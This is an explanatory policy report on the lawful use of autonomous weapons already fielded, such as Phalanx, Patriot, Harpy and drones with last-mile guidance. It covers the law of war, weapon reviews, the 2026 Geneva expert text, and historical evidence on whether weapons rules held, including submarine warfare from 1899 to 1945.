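# Rules on the use of autonomous weapons already in service

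## Autonomous weapons in service and the law that already governs their use

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, including sea mines and the radar-guided guns that protect warships from incoming missiles. Public debate has mostly concerned the prospect of machines that hunt people across a battlefield. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether to ban such machines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Meanwhile, autonomous weapons have spread, and many governments now have to decide how to limit weapons that they or their rivals already own.

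A rule on use governs when, where, how or against whom a force may use a weapon, but possession stays lawful. Any new such rule would add to the law of war, which lawyers usually call international humanitarian law. This law consists of the treaties and custom that limit how armed conflict is fought.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An attack has four steps. A person or machine must detect an object, identify it (for example, as a tank or a tractor), select it as the target, and engage it, that is, use force against it.

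The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, watch video from the aircraft in a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres away. They work out what they are looking at, choose a target and release the missile. An autopilot may hold the aircraft on course, and the missile steers itself towards the spot the crew mark with a laser, but neither chooses the target.

The software in a decision-support system sifts imagery, intercepted signals and other data and proposes targets or courses of action, but an officer decides whether to strike. If a force connects the software's output directly to a weapon and removes the officer's approval step, the combination functions as an autonomous weapon, even though neither part was one before.

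The fullest short account of how an autonomous weapon works is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a general pattern that represents a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a tank or the pulse of an air-defence radar. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore knows what kind of target it should hit and within what area, but cannot know which specific target it will hit, or exactly when and where.

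A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. The US Defense Department's definition, which Conn (2016) quotes, expressly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override, provided that they can select and engage targets without further human input. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, or only in "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen.

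### What armed forces already field

| Type | Example | What picks the target | What a person can do after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence gun | Phalanx | The gun's computer, from radar tracks | Watch, and stop the gun |
| Air-defence missile | Patriot | An operator, or the computer in automatic mode | Approve launches, or stop them |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Harpy | The munition's seeker, from radar emissions | Nothing |
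| Self-launching sea mine | CAPTOR | The mine's computer, from a submarine's sound | Nothing |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Ukrainian first-person-view drones | The pilot, on a video screen | Steer or abort until the link fails |

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radar, which the US Navy and many other navies mount on their ships. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last five kilometres to a ship in under 17 seconds, which is too little time for a crew to find, identify, select and fire on several missiles by hand. In automatic mode, the gun therefore does all of this itself while a sailor watches. The US Army has used a land version to shoot down rockets and mortar shells over its bases. Active protection systems, which destroy anti-tank rockets just before they hit a vehicle, also work automatically and have even less time to react.

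Crews can operate Patriot, an American missile battery that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, in two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator authorises each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches at anything that meets its threat criteria unless the operator prevents it. Human approval has not always prevented mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

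The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles an area until its seeker detects radar emissions and then dives into their source. It is valuable largely because a force can launch it without knowing where the enemy's radars are. Self-launching sea mines stay in place until they detect a target. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War design, was moored in deep water with a torpedo in a capsule. When its sensors matched a sound to a submarine, it released the torpedo to chase the vessel. Russia and China have reportedly stocked mines of related kinds.

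Most of these weapons work under conditions that reduce the danger to civilians. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are stationary, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, adds in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the crews of automatic defences usually work alongside them and so notice when the surroundings change, and that a simple target profile (a shell or missile in the sky) makes it easier to understand what might trigger the weapon. Mines are the main exception, and Harpy is another.

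These conditions come from practice as much as from law. They also result in good part from the weapons' design, since a gun built for a ship stays on the ship. The ICRC sees a trend towards loosening the conditions, and PAX points to more complex target recognition, greater mobility, and swarms of cooperating weapons as the developments behind that worry.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

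Automatic terminal guidance has spread fastest in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A first-person-view drone is a small craft, often carrying an explosive charge, that a pilot flies using live video. Radio jamming cuts the video, often just as the drone nears its target. With last-mile targeting, according to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot clicks on an object on the screen while the link still works, and the software tracks that object and flies the drone towards it after the link fails.

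Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that Ukraine had about 10,000 such drones, or 0.5 percent of purchases, but cautioned that the true total might be much higher. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated there that Ukrainian forces wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones they bought that year. That would mean about a million, each three or four times as likely to hit as a drone under remote control. That was a goal, and it does not show how many arrived. However, C. J. Chivers of the *New York Times*, in a December 2025 article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, found drones with new autonomous features "in daily combat use" along a front of roughly 800 miles. Chivers describes one strike in which, after human-piloted drones had missed, a drone called Bumblebee kept its sensors on a building in Borysivka, corrected its own heading and speed, and exploded against an outside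 wall. It was unclear whether the strike hurt any Russian soldiers.

In August 2026, the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal (2026) reported that drones increasingly complete their missions after jamming cuts off the operator, citing an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment. Russia has also deployed lock-on drones, according to the news report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. According to the same report, Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike. Armed forces have also used semi-autonomous weapons with AI assistance in Sudan, in Gaza, and in Iran and the Gulf, though less is public about how much the software did.

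A drone that only locks on to a target its pilot has found, identified and selected is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own.

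Software is also taking over the job of finding targets, which narrows the gap between these drones and autonomous weapons. Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quotes a description of software that spots a target a kilometre away, possibly before the pilot has noticed it, and draws a square around it. If the drone can also fly itself to the marked target, the pilot's click between those two steps is the only thing left for a human to do. A software change could remove the click, and nobody could see that change from outside the aircraft. These drones are therefore the hardest to write rules for, even though most of them fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon today.

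### Three duties that apply to every attack

The parties to the Conventional Weapons Convention reaffirmed in 2019 that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and even governments that oppose new rules accept this. The law's main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and much of their substance also binds states outside the treaty as customary law. These duties fall on people, and in the ICRC's reading, those who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness themselves and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine.

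Suppose a commander wants to destroy the air-defence radars along a stretch of enemy coast and launches a radar-hunting munition that will search the strip for two hours.

Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A commander using a munition designed to hit air-defence radars must be satisfied that its target profile will not also match an airport's radar or a fishing boat's navigation set. If the profile is sound, these radars are fairly safe to leave to a machine, because they are military objectives by nature, however they are being used at the time. Other objects gain and lose that status. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian service before the strike. A sensor that recognises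 buses would register the same thing both times. People are harder still to leave to a machine, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded is protected immediately but may give off the same heat as before.

The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose one of the radars stands on an empty headland and another in the yard of a hospital. Both are lawful targets in themselves. Their emissions may be identical, and the munition's seeker does not detect what surrounds them. An officer choosing between the two would probably strike the first and hesitate over the second, but nobody makes that choice after launch. The commander therefore has to judge before launch whether a strike would be acceptable at each place in the strip where a radar might plausibly be, including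 the place where it would cause the most civilian harm.

The rules on precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A sailor watching a Phalanx can fulfil this last duty by stopping the gun if an airliner appears. Nobody can recall the munition over the coast, so its user has to take precautions before launch, by setting it to search a smaller strip, cutting the flight from two hours to twenty minutes, waiting until intelligence shows that the civilians have gone, or using a different weapon.

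The ICRC concludes from this that a commander must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is a demanding reading, and a government lawyer could argue that the treaty tolerates more uncertainty, because its requirements depend on what is feasible and what the attacker expects. But the core of the ICRC's argument is sound. If no person will look at the target before impact, people can carry out the three duties only before activation, and the assessment gets harder the longer the weapon is active and the larger the area it covers. A pilot who clicks on a vehicle seconds before the link drops has the same duties, but they concern a single object in plain view.

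### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers are supposed to review a weapon well before commanders receive it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For the radar-hunting munition, the reviewers would want test results on how often the seeker confuses civil radars with military ones. They might approve its use over open sea but not near a port.

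A weapon whose software keeps learning after activation is harder to review, because the version that attacks may differ from the one reviewers approved. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain how a weapon functions, they may be unable to limit its effects, and the weapon may then be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere.

Networked weapons, which draw on whichever sensor or computer is available, raise a different difficulty. Aurel Sari wrote in October 2026 on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, that if everything such a weapon can draw on counts as part of it, states might have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon. Sari doubts that anyone has settled whether governments intended this.

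The greater weakness of legal review is that each state reviews its own weapons, few publish the results, and no outside body checks them. Even when a review attaches sensible conditions to a weapon, other governments will seldom learn what they are. Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted at the final session of the Geneva expert talks, on 4 September 2026, that each state conducts such reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

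### Bans, design requirements and rules on use

Governments that want to go beyond these general duties can write three kinds of rule. A ban forbids a weapon's use and usually its making and possession too, as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does for anti-personnel mines. A design requirement permits a weapon only if it has certain features. The Conventional Weapons Convention's amended protocol on mines, for instance, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A rule on use limits how forces may use a weapon without restricting its possession or design. The same Convention's protocol on incendiary weapons forbids forces to drop them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, but any party may keep them.

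The ICRC's proposal combines prohibitions, design requirements and limits on use in one instrument. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would require all others to have a means of deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction, and would restrict their targets and the area, duration and situations of their use. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told journalists that the organisation was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

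Once armed forces have a weapon, the usual option is to regulate its use rather than ban it, and the reasons for this apply fairly strongly here. No navy would give up some of these defences, because a ship without an automatic gun may be sunk. Forces have already paid for the weapons, trained on them and planned around them. The danger to civilians also depends on where a weapon is used. A Phalanx gun may be harmless to them when fired over the open ocean but dangerous when fired above a city, and a ban on the gun would cover both uses. Patriot crews can even change the system's level of autonomy. The ICRC observes that some of the most effective prohibitions, such as the one on blinding laser weapons, came before armed forces had widely developed and used the weapon. Air-defence guns and radar-hunting munitions passed that stage long ago.

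Governments moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to banning them after armies had used them for most of a century, and the ICRC cites this as a precedent. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and a rule on autonomous weapons that left out the states with the most of them would fail to achieve much of its purpose. Russia already resists measures short of a ban. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said there was no convincing case for any new restriction or prohibition and that states should choose their own methods of human control, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

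Compliance with a rule on use is hard to verify because outsiders rarely witness the conduct it governs. Inspectors can count stockpiled mines or take one apart to look for a self-destruct fuse, but a commander's own side holds the information on whether the commander limited a munition's search to twenty minutes.

### The 2026 expert text

The nearest thing to an agreed international starting point is the set of elements that the Convention's group of government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years and 30 days of formal meetings. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states backed the text. It characterises lethal autonomous weapons by what they can do and affirms that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions and restrictions. It also calls for human judgement and control, sets out measures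 to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and covers responsibility and accountability. The group submitted it for endorsement at the Convention's review conference in November 2026.

The text is not binding. The day before its adoption, France reminded the other delegations that it was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, according to the UN's transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, thought that the final version did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but gave a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Several paragraphs say what states "must" do, but Türkiye stated for the record before joining the consensus that it reads the word as restating each state's existing obligations without adding any.

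## How to judge whether a weapons rule held

Nobody can yet observe whether the 2026 expert text will change how armed forces use autonomous weapons. The best available evidence is the record of earlier rules on other weapons, but counting only breaches is a misleading way to judge those rules. A landlocked state will keep a promise not to lay sea mines, however weak the rule is. A rule that a navy keeps in some battles and breaks in others may still have spared thousands of sailors, even though a count of breaches would rank it below the landlocked state's promise.

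### Five tests

Five questions give a fairer picture of a past rule.

1. Did the rule bind the states that had the weapon?
2. Did keeping it cost those states something they wanted?
3. Could other states see a breach and tell who had committed it?
4. Did anyone answer a breach, for instance with retaliation, sanctions or prosecutions?
5. Did the rule survive a war or a change of government?

Perfect compliance with a rule is little evidence that a similar rule would hold for weapons that armed forces value if no state with the weapon accepted it, or if states gave up nothing by following it. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) quotes the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it is hard to call a ban successful when most of the world has ratified it but the weapon's makers and users have not. For example, no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting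 nuclear weapons. But a state can change its conduct under pressure from a treaty it refused to sign, so behaviour matters more than signatures.

If a rule bound armed states and required them to give something up, the questions about visibility and response help explain why it held or broke. Asking these questions about autonomous weapons shows whether the same conditions exist for them. The answers are usually matters of degree. CNAS, a Washington think tank, points out that few agreements have no violations and that a partly successful one can still reduce harm.

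### Why a clean record can mislead

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment does little to explain why. They traced most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity to comply or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation and technical help over sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but disagreed with the recommendation.

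They compare the mistake to that of a school board member checking whether cuts to an orchestra's rehearsals did any harm. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating a rule they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that governments picked rules that were easy to keep.

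Downs and colleagues call the missing quantity the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model shows why depth matters for enforcement. Suppose two states agree to cut tariffs. A state that cheats gains *G* once, and then loses *L* in each later period in which the other state retaliates by withdrawing its own cuts. If retaliation lasts *n* periods, and a state values each period at 95% of the one before, then in simplified form cheating does not pay as long as

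*G* ≤ *L* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

As the agreed cut gets larger, *G* grows faster than *L*. In their example, which starts from tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation, which raises the bracket to 19, supports a cut of only about 37%. For a rule on weapons, *G* is the military advantage of breaking it. A state that expects the war to end soon has fewer periods of retaliation to fear.

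Cold War arms control partly supports this argument. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number. SALT II, in 1979, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The two sides could comply with such limits while doing much of what they had already planned.

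The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required far more, and the parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret. According to the historical work that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held back its response to those it knew about. The treaty did well on the tests about armed states and cost, but badly on those about visibility and response. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Even so, the American carriers were only about 9% over the limit, and without one they would probably have been larger. The treaty may have restrained states more than SALT did, even though SALT had fewer violations.

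The argument shows that high compliance cannot prove enforcement unnecessary, but its proponents acknowledge that it does not prove enforcement necessary. Some later treaties made deep cuts with little provision for punishment, including the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (INF) and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut accountable warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so nobody can say how many missiles the Soviet Union would have kept otherwise.

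Judging a rule on use also requires estimating what forces would have done without it. The ban on blinding lasers, for instance, has never been broken, but it left armies free to use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Useful evidence includes what forces did before the rule, what they did in wars where it did not apply, and whether commanders asked for exemptions.

### Compliance in wars from 1900 to 1991

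The political scientist James Morrow studied when states follow the laws of war, using 48 wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) gives the main results, and the book *Order within Anarchy* (2014) is a longer version. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of the book, gives the method and figures in detail.

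Each case records how one state treated one enemy on one subject over a whole war. Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War is one case, and France's treatment of German prisoners is another. Researchers searched histories and press reports, rated how grave and frequent the violations were, and combined the two ratings into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases they could rate from evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none.

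Compliance differed most by subject. It was best on chemical and biological weapons, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners, and it was worst on civilians. Morrow explains this order by who can commit a breach. A soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders but can release gas only if headquarters has issued it. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot easily tell indiscipline from policy, and retaliation for indiscipline can lead the other side to break the rule as a matter of policy. Officers or programmers would normally set the search time of a loitering munition, so on this reasoning a limit on search time should be easier to keep than a rule about prisoners, if the enemy can detect a breach.

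The good score for chemical weapons is partly a product of the method. The researchers assumed that every state could have acquired them, and recorded full compliance whenever the specialist histories mentioned no use. A state that never owned a gas shell therefore counts as having obeyed. At least one side broke the rules on these weapons in 23 of 102 pairs of enemies, but the other 79 pairs include both states that chose not to use them and states that had none. A rule's rank can also mislead. Bombing and conduct at sea score better than average, although at least one side committed violations in 60 of 80 pairs for bombing and in 38 of 50 at sea. They rank well mainly because the treatment of civilians was worse, with violations in 88 of 90 pairs.

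Morrow also found strong signs of reciprocity. The two sides' compliance differed by more than one level in only 76 of 1,066 comparisons. Once one side had committed a first violation, the model's estimated chance that the other would commit one within five days was almost five in six. Morrow found only seven cases in which a state chose restraint while its enemy often committed major violations, and most of these concerned enemy wounded. The data do not show how often fear of retaliation prevented a breach, because a war in which both sides complied looks the same whether they feared retaliation or would have complied anyway.

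The effect of ratifying a treaty is less clear. In the raw figures, full compliance was almost as common when at least one side had not ratified the relevant treaty (39%) as when both had (42%). After allowing for the subject of the rules and other factors, Morrow found that ratification by both sides strengthened reciprocity and somewhat improved compliance. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more than those that had not, but ratification alone made little difference to other governments. Part of the difference among democracies comes from bombing, which they did a great deal of and which no treaty specifically covered.

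Selection is a problem here too, since governments that already mean to obey a rule may be the ones that ratify it. Morrow treats a democracy's ratification as a signal of its intentions, which is compatible with the treaty itself adding little. Other researchers have reached conflicting results on whether the laws of war change behaviour at all. Chilton used a survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* because observational data had not settled the debate, and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

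Morrow estimates that a given state has about a 15% chance of committing its first violation on a given subject in the first month of a war, and a chance above 40% by the end of the first year. The daily risk falls by more than half within the first month. Only nine serious first violations came after a year of fighting, and the offender was clearly losing in just one of them, contrary to the common belief that late offenders are typically states facing defeat. The data also did not support the prediction of Morrow's own model that late offenders would be states close to victory.

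A rule that has lasted through a war's opening weeks has passed a real test, but its record in a short war is not enough to judge how it would hold up in a long one. The median war in the data lasted 237 days.

Early breaches often came from an imbalance between the two sides. Morrow examined 17 cases in which a state committed serious violations much earlier than the statistics predicted, and judged that in at least 11 the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated in kind. In August 1914, for example, France began seizing German merchant ships in breach of a 1907 convention. Germany could not do the same to French shipping because the British navy had confined its fleet to harbour. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, makes the general point that a state may break a rule because the rule hurts it more than the enemy, or because it hurts the enemy so much that nobody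 expects the enemy to comply. A limit on autonomous weapons could create such an imbalance if, say, only one side depended on them to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

### How many agreements provide for checking

At a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight, using a database at Uppsala University (*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026). They used four categories: verification by an independent body, reporting by the states themselves, consultation only, and no oversight. Nearly 40% of the agreements, or roughly 50, had no oversight. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, and none from the 2000s.

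Wan and colleagues conclude that governments build inspection systems only when they are vulnerable to each other and have some trust in each other, and that these conditions ended after the 1990s. The dates fit that explanation, but a count of treaty provisions cannot establish it or measure whether states kept the agreements. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, class the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as successes although neither requires formal inspections, while the INF treaty had inspections and still collapsed in 2019. An agreement may not need inspectors if breaches are easy to see or if nobody wants to break it.

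The categories may also be rough, since the work took only two days. Wan and colleagues list SALT among the treaties with independent inspection, whereas Lamberth and Scharre note that the two governments relied on their own intelligence to check it. This does not affect the figures for the 1990s and 2000s, but it is a reason to treat them as approximate. The figures are still a useful warning about what governments are likely to accept, because independent inspection of autonomous weapons would go against the pattern of the past quarter-century.

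### Lists of factors said to predict success

Several scholars have tried to use past cases to identify what makes a weapon easy or hard to regulate. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, gives six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, disruptiveness, notoriety, and whether military doctors can treat the wounds. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merges these with eight factors of her own into twelve conditions that favour a ban. According to Lamberth and Scharre, whether states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, and on the fear of retaliation, while whether they can achieve one depends on a clear rule, the ability to comply, the ability to verify, and the number of states needed.

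| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Lamberth and Scharre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon is highly effective | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |
| Weapon is already in wide service | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders, since more states must agree |
| Weapon is new | Mixed record | Hinders | Not a separate factor |
| Weapon upsets the balance of power or social order | Prompts attempts that rarely succeed | Hinders | Makes states want limits |
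| Weapon causes needless suffering | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Rule is clear | Not a separate factor | Helps | Helps |
| Others can identify breaches | Not a separate factor | Helps | Helps |

All three lists give great weight to military value. This is their most credible point, and it matches what the model of Downs and colleagues predicts. The evidence on novelty conflicts. A new weapon has few defenders inside the armed forces, but governments know less about what they would be giving up.

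The lists also differ in what they count as success. Watts mainly asks whether states will accept regulation, Crootof whether a ban works, and Lamberth and Scharre whether behaviour changes. This explains part of the disagreement over disruptive weapons, because such a weapon may well make governments want a rule but also make them unlikely to keep it.

Lamberth and Scharre claim that an agreement's legal status has little effect on its success, which fits poorly with the finding that ratification by both sides strengthens reciprocity. Both could be partly right. Informal understandings can hold when both rivals benefit, and legal commitments can fail, as they did over gas in the First World War, but ratification may still make a modest difference on average. The choice between a non-binding text soon and a treaty much later may therefore matter.

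Lamberth and Scharre argue that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules permitting some uses. They attribute this to simplicity, because enemies can more easily coordinate on "never" than on "only here". The explanation is sensible, but they also observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of limited value. States tend to ban weapons they can spare and restrict those they intend to keep, so bans may have held better because of the weapons they covered more than their wording. The statistical evidence on how much clarity matters is also inconclusive. Morrow found that when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, states retaliated about as strongly against disputed violations as against clear ones, but the comparison included only ten disputed violations.

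Too few cases exist to resolve such questions. Twelve yes-or-no factors allow 4,096 combinations, far more than the number of weapons rules in history. The factors are also correlated, since an effective weapon is usually a widely deployed one, and the scholars who decide whether a weapon was "disruptive" already know what happened to it. Studying only successes makes the problem worse. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, draws lessons from six treaties and notes that a weaker agreement preceded each of them. To learn whether weak agreements lead to strong ones, a reader would need to know how many weak agreements were never followed by a strong one.

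The lists work better as prompts for examining a particular rule than as a way to calculate its chances of success. Applied to autonomous weapons, they have so far given little reason to expect a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found features on both sides but judged that states were unlikely to agree to specific regulation in the immediate future. Crootof found that only one of the twelve conditions, civil society engagement, clearly favoured a ban, but added that states may regulate what they will not prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons.

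## Submarines, bombers and poison gas, 1899 to 1945

When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, both had promised to limit their use of three weapons they already had. They had agreed not to sink merchant ships before making the crews safe, not to bomb undefended cities, and not to use poison gas first. Germany abandoned the promise on merchant ships within about six weeks, and Britain followed in the spring of 1940. The limits on bombing collapsed within a year. Yet neither country used gas against the other before Germany surrendered in 1945.

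In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Legro (1994) compared the three cases because they involved the same two states in the same war, so different stakes cannot explain the different results. The conduct of Italy, Japan and the United States provides further tests.

### The duty to make a merchant crew safe

Under the older law, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship signalled it to stop, sent a party to inspect its papers and cargo, and normally took it into port, where a court decided whether the captor could keep it. The warship could sink the merchant ship in some circumstances, but only after getting the people on board to safety. German submarines ignored this procedure in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the conflict. Britain then tried and failed to have submarines abolished. A 1922 treaty would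 have let states punish offending captains as if for piracy, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied the old procedure to submarines. It left out the criminal penalty of 1922, as one of Dönitz's lawyers later pointed out in a speech held in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg archive. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but the parties restated the submarine rule in the London Protocol that November. A submarine may not sink a merchant ship before putting the ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the people in them are safe in the sea and weather at the time, because land is near or another ship can pick them up.

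Germany accepted this rule twice. In 1935 it promised to keep the rule whatever other powers did, according to Hansard (1935), the record of the British Parliament. It was then the first state to accede to the Protocol, according to *Submarine and Place of Safety*, a 1941 comment in the *American Journal of International Law*.

A submarine could hardly perform this duty without giving up the concealment it was built for. *Current Doctrine Submarines* (1944), a manual from the US Navy's Submarine Force, Pacific Fleet, described the essence of a successful attack as its "unseen and unheard execution". To stop and search a ship, a submarine had to surface, where a few hits from a small gun could leave it unable to dive. If it did dive, it could stay under for about 36 hours at most, at no more than two knots, so an enemy who knew its position could hunt it down. It also had no room for the people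 it was supposed to save, since the most common German type already carried about 45 men in a cramped hull. *Down Went McGinty*, a 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, concluded that an ordinary submarine on the open sea could not provide a place of safety without help. According to a book review from the Naval Submarine League, Hyman Rickover, then a lieutenant and later head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, argued in 1935 that navies would have to abandon the rule whatever the treaties required.

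Hitler at first ordered the U-boats to obey the rules, because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning, killing 112 people. Its captain claimed to have mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. The British government treated the sinking as deliberate.

According to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. Over the same weeks Germany widened its exceptions to the rule. On 21 September it ordered U-boats to attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel, and on 17 October to attack every enemy merchant ship without warning. By 18 January 1940 they could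 sink almost any ship, including neutrals, near enemy coasts where Germany could pretend a mine had sunk them. American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships were exempt. Britain's precautions against breaches of the rule were reasonable, but they made every merchant ship a threat to a surfaced submarine, which made the rule more dangerous for U-boats to follow.

The United States dropped the rule at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when Admiral Harold Stark ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan, according to HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan*, Joel Holwitt's history of the decision. American officers had planned this while lawyers were still debating the navy's instructions on the law of war, so it was not a response to Japanese submarine attacks. The commanders at sea were less prepared. Wisecup (2010),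 in another review of the book, reports that pre-war training had taught many of them to expect criminal punishment if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Holwitt (2009) describes crews reinventing their tactics in combat and superiors removing captains for lack of aggression. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal applied the Protocol to Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats and was charged with unrestricted submarine warfare. The tribunal declined to hold him guilty over armed British merchant ships, but found that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones broke the Protocol. Governments had known about such zones from the First World War and had written no exception for them. The defence argued that aircraft had made it impossible to rescue crews. According to the text on PHDN, the judges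 answered that a captain who cannot rescue the crew must let the ship pass.

Even so, none of the ten-year sentence they gave Dönitz was for these breaches of the rules on submarine warfare, as the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* notes. They cited a British order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific from its first day of war. The Protocol is still in force, with 53 parties according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, and governments have agreed no newer treaty on submarine warfare.

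### Limits on bombing that never became a treaty

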